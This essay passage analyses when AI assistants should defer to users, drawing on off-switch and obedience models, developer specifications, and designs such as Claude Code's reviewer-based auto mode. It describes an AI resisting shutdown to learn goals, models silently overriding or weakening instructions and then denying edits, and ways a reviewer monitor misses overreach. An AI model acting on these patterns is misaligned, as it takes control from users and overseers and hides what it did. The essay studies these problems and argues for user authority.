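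The gain of 0.04 doesn't account for the interruption. If a good email saves Helen five minutes, that gain is worth about 12 seconds of her time, which probably doesn't justify a prompt that breaks her concentration. For an attentive user, the gain is worth over two minutes, well above the minute it takes to read a draft.

The result changes if a bad action loses 15 instead of 5. Acting at once is then worth −0.60, asking the attentive user is still worth 0.87, and asking the habitual approver is worth −0.42. With the habitual approver, the assistant does best not to act, since she would probably let a bad action through. So when the stakes are high and the user isn't reading, her approval is not enough to justify the action. The assistant should hold the email until she has looked at it properly.

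Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people choose by a version of the noisy-choice formula and therefore err mostly when little is at stake. With the formula's reliability parameter set to 1, the user would approve 73% of the good actions and fewer than 1% of the bad ones, and asking her would be worth 0.65. Helen, by contrast, hardly ever refuses a good draft and doesn't notice a bad one. A developer who used the standard formula would therefore overrate what her approval adds.

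### Aims that can't be ranked

Helen might also look unreliable because she is ambivalent. If she wants both quiet and control, she may approve a draft on Tuesday and object to a similar one on Wednesday without making a mistake on either day. An assistant that assumes she has a single scale of value has to treat the difference as noise. It would then conclude that her answers are weak evidence of what she wants, and would defer to her less.

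*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for a person with several aims. In this version of the game, she first answers a series of questions about which options she prefers, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from her answers, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her.

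When there is only one aim, the results match the earlier ones. A robot has a reason to ask a person who sometimes errs only if it is unsure of her preferences. The paper also includes 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 imperfect comparisons. A robot that kept only its best guess about the person's preferences never asked.

When the person has several aims, each option has several scores, and the robot can't always say which option is better overall. Benavoli and colleagues consider two ways to narrow the choice. One keeps every option that no other option beats across her aims. The other keeps only options that are the best for at least one aim. Suppose four arrangements score as follows for Helen:

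| Arrangement | Quiet | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every email, showing recipient and price | 1 | 5 |
| Ask only about emails that mention money | 4 | 4 |
| Send everything without asking | 5 | 0 |
| Ask about every email, without showing details | 1 | 2 |

Both rules eliminate the last arrangement, which is no quieter than the first and gives Helen less control. The first rule keeps the other three, but the second also eliminates the compromise because it isn't the best option for either aim. Many people in her position would choose that compromise, so an assistant helping an ambivalent user should probably use the first rule.

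Benavoli and colleagues state their results only for cases in which one option dominates the other, and say that the robot would be undecided in all other cases. They expect the robot to ask more often when a person has several aims, because several aims are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove this.

They are right that the assistant should ask, but there is a better reason than uncertainty. If Helen is ambivalent, she has no ranking of the three arrangements for the assistant to discover, however well it knows her. Asking lets her decide, which makes the arrangement her own.

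The assistant should therefore ask her about the arrangement, not about another email. Until she answers, the obvious default is the rule she has already set.

Benavoli and colleagues show that when the model penalises communication, a robot that is certain of a person's wishes never asks, even if that person makes no mistakes. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for communicating. Helen's complaint about the prompts was a penalty of this kind, and an assistant that learned only from complaints would learn to stop asking.

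### When the assistant thinks it knows better

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it expects to do better that way. The main objection is that an assistant that defers only while it finds the user informative will stop deferring once it believes it can judge better than she can.

In the worked case, the attentive user never approves a bad action, but she refuses 3% of good ones. Once the assistant thinks that fewer than about 0.6% of its actions are bad, those needless refusals outweigh the errors she would catch, so under the formula it should stop asking. For the habitual approver, the threshold is about 4.2%.

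An assistant could also cross these thresholds by mistake. If it counted each approval from a user who clicks through out of habit as independent evidence that its emails are safe, it could soon become confident enough to stop consulting even an attentive user.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person who knows what she wants gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot can follow each order or not. They define the robot's autonomy advantage as

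autonomy advantage = average value of what the robot does − average value of what she ordered

A robot that learns a user's preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she sometimes errs, provided its model of her is correct. But it can do better only by disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by ignoring them, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

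If the robot's model of the person is wrong, the "autonomy advantage" can become "rebellion regret". A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, because it treats some reasonable choices as mistakes. Suppose Helen's assistant knows that she cares about speed and profit but not that she likes to write to old clients in her own words. When she rewrites a good letter, the assistant counts this only as wasted time. A model with extra, irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, which is the safer error.

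Milli and colleagues also suggest a warning sign. A robot that acts on the preferences that best explain a person's orders should nearly always follow the first order. If it finds no reason to follow that order, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. By this test, an assistant that thought Helen's rule was pointless on the first day should have concluded that it didn't understand her yet. The test is less useful after forty approvals, because by then the assistant has a record that seems to support its own view.

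Researchers who worry about much more capable AI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that has three candidate goals and believes its programmers know which one is right. It starts to pursue one, sees the programmers move to shut it down, and infers that this goal is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right.

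Suppose a compromise between the two goals would be worth 4, and the programmers would achieve 7 by themselves because they know the right goal. Shutting down then looks best to the AI. But it might achieve 10 if it could avoid being shut down, learn the goal by watching the programmers, and then pursue it more skilfully than they can. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now. Similarly, an office assistant that Helen tells to stop might instead read three years of her old emails, work out what she would have approved, and carry on.

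In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

One reply is that this would be no great loss, because if the assistant has learned what Helen wants, it will do it, and asking would only waste her time. Arbital accepts a version of this: if we knew how to build an AI that would reliably end up with the right values, we could let it learn and then act. The worry is that an AI could learn everything it can and still end up confident of the wrong thing.

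Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such an AI might ask many questions without ever asking whether people want the paperclips. Similarly, an assistant could ask Helen which greeting she prefers but assume that she wants every email sent.

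The disagreement depends largely on how far we can trust the learning. I think we have good reason to doubt it for assistants like Helen's. Behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants without assumptions about how she errs. A mistaken assumption won't necessarily make the assistant less certain, and more data could make it surer of a wrong answer. The objection is weaker as a prediction about today's assistants, since few of them decide whether to ask by calculating the value of deferring. But any developer who removes prompts once a model seems confident enough follows the same reasoning.

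### Authority as a limit

Some people reject the idea that deference should depend on what the assistant learns from it. They think Helen is entitled to decide how independent her assistant is, and that her decision is a limit on what it may do rather than more evidence about what would be best for her.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* similarly argues that an AI should allow for the possibility that its whole way of learning from its programmers is wrong, in some way that it can't express as a probability. The programmers therefore need to be able to observe and correct its behaviour even after it has learned what it can from them.

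We already expect human assistants to defer in this way. If a client tells her accountant to ask before moving any money, being 99% sure that she would agree doesn't entitle him to move it without asking. He would be overstepping even if he was right. If she signs his requests without reading them, he may think less of her judgment, but he should still ask because it's her money.

The toddler in the car doesn't count against this view, because a child has no authority over the car. The same is true of a similar case in Milli and colleagues, in which a car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving. They say the car should certainly defer to its owner when she takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow. An adult who makes careless decisions about her own email is more like the owner than the child.

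Following Helen's rule could waste some of her time, and we can estimate how much from the worked case. Suppose a good email is worth 1, or five minutes of her time, and each interruption takes away 0.1, or 30 seconds. If she is a habitual approver, asking is worth about 0.34 per email and acting at once 0.40, so following the rule would lose her about 12 minutes over forty emails. If she is attentive, dropping the rule would lose her about 75 minutes over the same number. On these figures, the assistant would have to be at least 86% sure that she wasn't reading to justify dropping the rule, even if it gave her authority no weight.

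The loss is therefore modest for one caterer. It would be much larger for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, where asking about each could make it useless. Milli and colleagues' result also implies that obedience most hurts the users who give the worst instructions, because they have the most to gain from an assistant that ignores them. Defenders of the authority view have to accept that it will leave some users worse off.

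The view also leaves a lot to interpretation, because it lets Helen decide without settling what she has decided. Her rule was an instruction, but her complaint that the prompts were annoying was not obviously a request to stop them. I think the assistant should treat the complaint as a good reason to propose a different rule, and keep to the old one until she answers. It can use evidence about her wishes to choose what to suggest, how to word a prompt and what to do within its limits, but only she can change those limits.

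A user can also give permission carelessly. Someone who clicks "Always Allow" to get rid of a prompt has technically used her authority. An assistant that respects her authority should still interpret the permission narrowly, because she can easily extend it later but may not be able to undo what the assistant has done. Her authority also covers only her own affairs, so she can't accept the risk of wrong allergy information on a client's behalf.

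### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's rules are closer to the authority view. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command, which covers the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from the company, developers and users. They should do this even if some people would object to the outcome. The company reasoned that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

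The October 2026 revision says more about cases where a user's instructions and apparent wishes differ. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it criticises models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases users didn't foresee. It also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's. If the model expects that a user wouldn't endorse their own request on reflection, it should check with them. It also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.

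Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also adds a subsection on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using such context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. Under that advice, an assistant could use Helen's forty approvals to write better drafts, but not to cancel her rule.

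He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Helen's case is hard because she has a clear rule that she doesn't use, and she has complained about it but not withdrawn it. The principle of checking with her seems right, but it leaves open how often to ask when she is already tired of questions.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution tells Claude to give weight to its principals' instructions but also to avoid needless check-ins on simple tasks, and it allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Both companies therefore care about what a user would think on reflection. In the Model Spec passage, a prediction of what she would think is a reason to raise something with her, while the constitution uses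 it to judge whether her reliance on the model is acceptable.

Following the advice against needless check-ins would mean fewer prompts for Helen than following her own rule. A model that relies on judgment might handle that conflict well, for example by suggesting a narrower rule, but it is also freer to conclude that her rule doesn't matter.

There is some evidence that models do put their own judgment first without telling the user. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. He counted how often each model weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change:

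| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of all 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The two Claude models' rate for legal requests was 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the other models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model admitted substituting its own judgment in about three quarters. In another fifth, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

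These results don't show that the constitution is to blame, since the models differ in many other ways. The rates also depend on which requests he chose and what he counted as weakening an instruction. Some of the changes may have been improvements, or may have protected an employee from a harsh policy. But a model could offer any of them openly, as a suggestion next to the draft the user asked for.

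Silent changes are a particular problem for a user who doesn't read what she approves. If Helen asks for a firm email refusing a discount and the assistant softens it into an offer to negotiate, she can object at the permission prompt only if she opens the draft and remembers what she asked for. She would have a much better chance of objecting if the assistant told her at the top that it had changed her terms.

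## Designs for asking, learning and reviewing

Helen can object to a wrong price only if something draws her attention to it before the email goes out. An assistant can calculate when an interruption is worthwhile, learn from her answers how often to interrupt, or leave routine review to a second AI model. Researchers and companies have built all three kinds of system, which make different assumptions about how carefully a user answers.

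### Thresholds for acting and asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut offered to open the user's calendar when a message seemed to be about a meeting. It used the words in each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value for the user.

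If the only choices are acting and doing nothing, the assistant should act when the probability that she wants help is above

threshold = loss from unwanted help ÷ (loss from unwanted help + gain from wanted help)

If unwanted help is three times as bad as wanted help is good, the assistant should act only when it is more than 75% sure the user wants help.

Asking is usually a bit less useful than acting when the user wants help, but much less annoying when she doesn't. This gives two thresholds for how likely she is to want help. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

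For Helen's emails, suppose the values in minutes of her time are:

| Assistant's choice | She would want the email sent | She wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send it without asking | +5 | −60 |
| Ask, and she reads the draft | +4 | −1 |
| Leave it unsent | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should then leave the email unsent if it is less than 20% sure that she would want it sent, ask her if it is between 20% and about 98% sure, and send it without asking if it is more sure than that. For a delivery confirmation, where a mistake might lose her only ten minutes, the upper threshold falls to 90%. An assistant that was 95% sure about both kinds of email would send the delivery confirmation and ask about the one with the price.

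These figures assume that she reads the draft. Suppose instead that she spends five seconds clicking and catches only 13.6% of bad emails, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. Asking is then best only when the assistant is between about 91% and 99% sure. If it is 80% sure, it should ask her if she reads her drafts and hold the email if she doesn't.

LookOut had an easier problem than Helen's assistant, because a wrong guess only showed the user an unwanted calendar page or a draft appointment that she could edit before saving. It also learned which messages were relevant to scheduling by recording whether the user opened her calendar soon after reading them. This is better evidence than an approval, because opening a calendar takes more intention than clicking "yes".

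Users could set LookOut's two thresholds themselves. The system also waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time with longer messages. The paper reports no trial of whether people were better off with LookOut, so it supports the reasoning behind the design more strongly than it supports the product's usefulness.

### Checkpoints in a long task

Horvitz's calculation deals with one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so the right moment to ask also depends on how much work the agent would do before the next check.

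For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel. They typically checked the final result, searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step didn't appeal either, and one said of it, "I'd rather do it myself."

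The researchers' model places checks so as to minimise the expected time. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T*(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + T*(m − 1)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Time to check the work after step j |
| D | Time to search from step i + 1 to the first error, at step m |
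| F | Time to tell the agent how to fix it |
| R | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| T*(k) | Expected time to finish from step k with the best-placed checks |

The chance that the first error is at step m is the chance that every earlier step since the last check went right, multiplied by the chance that step m goes wrong. The algorithm starts from the final step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point.

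Suppose an assistant prepares ten price quotes for Helen and makes a mistake in the second that carries over into the rest. If she checks only at the end, the assistant has to redo nine quotes. If she also checks after the third, it has to redo two. But if the first mistake is in the ninth quote, it has to redo two either way, and the early check only means that she doesn't have to search the first three at the end.

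Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5% longer.

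All the tasks in this comparison contained an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those. Agents have also become more reliable, which reduces the benefit of checking, although the model would then place fewer checks.

Participants had come to look for mistakes and usually found one, so they had little chance to form a habit of approving. In the model, a user who checks will recognise an error, which requires a clear difference between right and wrong results. Real tasks don't always have one. In the early study, an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and people had trouble judging whether this was a mistake.

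The model also counts only time as a loss and assumes that the agent can redo its work. That assumption holds for a draft, which Helen's assistant can rewrite, but not for an email that a client has already read. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include other losses and require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems.

### Learning how often to ask

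In that study, everyone who did the same task had checks at the same points, although some people want more supervision than others. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks based on each developer's past decisions.

Developers can give Hedwig rules in ordinary language. It turns firm rules, such as never editing a particular folder, into fixed limits that the program enforces. It stores softer advice for the AI model to consult when relevant. Before saving a rule, Hedwig shows the developer how it has interpreted the rule.

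For actions that the fixed limits don't settle, Hedwig uses a classifier, a statistical model that scores each proposed action. The score depends on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It leads to one of three outcomes:

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Proceeds, and lists the action in a summary at the end |
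| 0.20 to 0.90 | Proceeds, and flags the action for the developer to inspect |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

The classifier updates after each decision, so approvals make permission requests for similar actions less likely and refusals make them more likely. A developer can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting everything else.

The middle outcome covers a wide range of scores. If we treat the score as the chance of approval, Hedwig goes ahead even with an action that the developer would refuse three times out of four. That may be acceptable for code that she can inspect and undo, but Helen would find out about a bad email only after it was sent.

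So far, Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only with two invented users, a cautious developer and a permissive one. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions from each and gave it two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files. They gave Claude Code the same tasks, with written instructions describing what each developer wanted. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes and the permissive one none.

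| | Questions to the cautious developer | Questions to the permissive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, according to the judge | 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | 6, including all 4 needed | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2, both needed | 0 |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer cared about but interrupted the permissive one unnecessarily. The researchers call the evaluation illustrative. They ran each test once and didn't count Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

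In a separate demonstration, the learned weight on risky types of change rose for the cautious developer and fell for the permissive one. According to the paper, a higher weight makes Hedwig more likely to proceed without asking, so we would expect the opposite pattern. Either the paper's explanation has the sign backwards or the classifier learned something odd.

A more basic problem is that the invented developers decided according to fixed preferences. They never approved anything out of tiredness or without reading it, so the test can't show what Hedwig would learn from someone like Helen.

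This matters because Hedwig also infers that a developer prefers fewer check-ins if she has approved at least 90% of its requests. It records that preference and stops asking her to review low-risk plans. Helen approved all forty of her emails, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of their prompts, so the rule would treat habitual approval as a request for a more independent assistant.

A careful user could easily qualify too. If fewer than one in ten of an agent's requests were bad, her approval rate would pass 90%, even if she wanted to see every request. If 15% were bad, a careful user who hated the prompts would approve only 85% and would see no fewer of them.

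A high approval rate would be better evidence that the agent can be trusted than that the user wants fewer questions, but only if she had read what she approved. Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes, and the 90% rule could take that into account. Shukla and colleagues instead suggest giving more weight to recent decisions because preferences change, but those are the least reliable decisions for a user with approval fatigue.

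The rule still requires a check for security-sensitive files, whatever the approval rate. A simple improvement would be for Hedwig to ask a developer whose approval rate passes 90% whether she wants fewer check-ins, instead of assuming she does.

### Leaving review to another model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, so review doesn't depend on the user reading prompts. The agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without review, but the second model checks most other actions before they run. By default, it blocks actions such as permanently deleting files that existed before the session, changing live systems, and sending sensitive data outside the project.

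Anthropic designed the reviewer to work in two stages. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the fast check flagged. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

The reviewer treats anything the agent adds to the user's request as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, to lift a block, the user must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers that action only once.

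She can also set boundaries in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". These hold until she lifts them, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds them by rereading the conversation each time, so a boundary can be lost when the software summarises a long session, as Yue's instruction was.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the action herself. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Any "ask" rule she has written still produces a prompt while auto mode is on.

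In Anthropic's test, the reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%), far more than the human testers refused. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it let through.

It did less well on subtler cases. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but taken something the user had said or done as consent. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could mean overwriting the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. An assistant would make the same mistake if it took Helen's approval of one price as permission to quote another.

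With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's rules and the model it runs on, so the current rate may be different.

The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but most of its blocks could still be mistakes if ordinary actions are far more common than overreach. If one action in 1,000 were overreach, there would be 100 cases in 100,000 actions. The reviewer would block 83 of them, along with about 400 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. Users who look through the blocked actions could get used to overriding them.

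Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

According to Anthropic's documentation, besides handling dangerous commands, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. Users often correct the agent's plans, so auto mode may remove some of the questions they answer best, along with the prompts they ignore.

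### The choice made by a default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as an opt-in preview in March. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that on 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on individual and team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The change also affects people who don't write software. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so an assistant that answers a caterer's email could soon start in auto mode.

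Vonk switched to Claude Code's auto mode in June, knowing what it did. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that a default differs from a choice like his because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic made the decision for those people, mostly on the basis of tests it had run or paid for.

Its main argument is that manual approval protects people poorly. The planted commands support that, but they don't show that users want a more independent agent. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, about eight in ten people preferred a system that asks before acting. Auto mode may be better for those who wanted to be asked for safety reasons, but not for those who wanted to make the decisions themselves, however good the reviewer is.

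Anthropic also chose the old default, which had serious problems. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks, and people who would otherwise have used that mode are much safer with a reviewer. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

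Auto mode is probably the better default for people who weren't reading permission prompts, as long as careful users notice the change and know how to reverse it. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode because of the new default. Users can switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab or save a different default, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. People who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code showed some of them a one-time offer to change it.

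Claude Code also offers the switch when users are likely to be careless. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission prompts for commands in manual mode can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Someone approving out of habit could choose it just to get rid of the prompts, as some users do with "Always Allow".

Critics have mostly questioned how reliable the reviewer is. Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would miss 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to limit what data and tools an agent can access. He earlier objected to AI-based protection against malicious instructions because its verdicts aren't fully predictable.

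Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without interruption. In *Running auto mode in production*, the company's article about three business customers, Vorwerck (2026) argues that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. That is a good reason for those businesses to choose auto mode, but it is less relevant to someone who asks an agent for one small thing at a time.

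### Helen's emails under each design

The designs would treat Helen's forty emails quite differently, assuming that she dropped her rule about approving every email and let each system decide when to ask:

| Design | What Helen would see | The email with last year's price |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz's thresholds | Prompts for emails that are doubtful or could do serious harm | Stopped if the assistant expects price mistakes to be serious and she reads the prompt |
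| Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints | A few groups of drafts to confirm | Stopped if she notices the price and nothing goes out before the check |
| Hedwig | Fewer prompts as her approvals add up | Probably sent, unless she had set a fixed limit |
| Auto mode | Few prompts, if any | Probably sent |

Auto mode would do badly here because its reviewer looks for a kind of danger that the email doesn't pose. Its default rules cover private details in messages to other people, but a caterer's price to her own client is not obviously private. The reviewer also doesn't see the contents of files the agent reads, so it couldn't compare the price with Helen's current list. Hyrax, which promotes automated code review, reports that the health company Garner Health added its own block on messages to other people because the default rules didn't cover that judgment.

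If Helen kept her rule and stated it in the conversation, auto mode would have the opposite problem, because the reviewer would treat the rule as a boundary and block each email. After three blocks in a row, the prompts would return, and she would be approving emails again, with the three blocked ones still unsent.

If Hedwig could narrow her rule, she could set a fixed limit on emails about prices and let the classifier learn about the rest. Her quick approvals of delivery confirmations could then never remove the check on prices. But she would have to think of that limit before the assistant made a mistake.

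The assistant could ask about the rule when it first becomes relevant. Claude Code's auto mode already does this the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its project folder. It asks the user whether to allow such reads from now on, block them from now on, or decide this time and be asked again. Helen's assistant could ask a similar question when it first drafts an email that includes a price. If she chose to decide each time, as most of Yan's participants did when they wrote their rules, later prompts should show the price in the draft beside the one on her current list.
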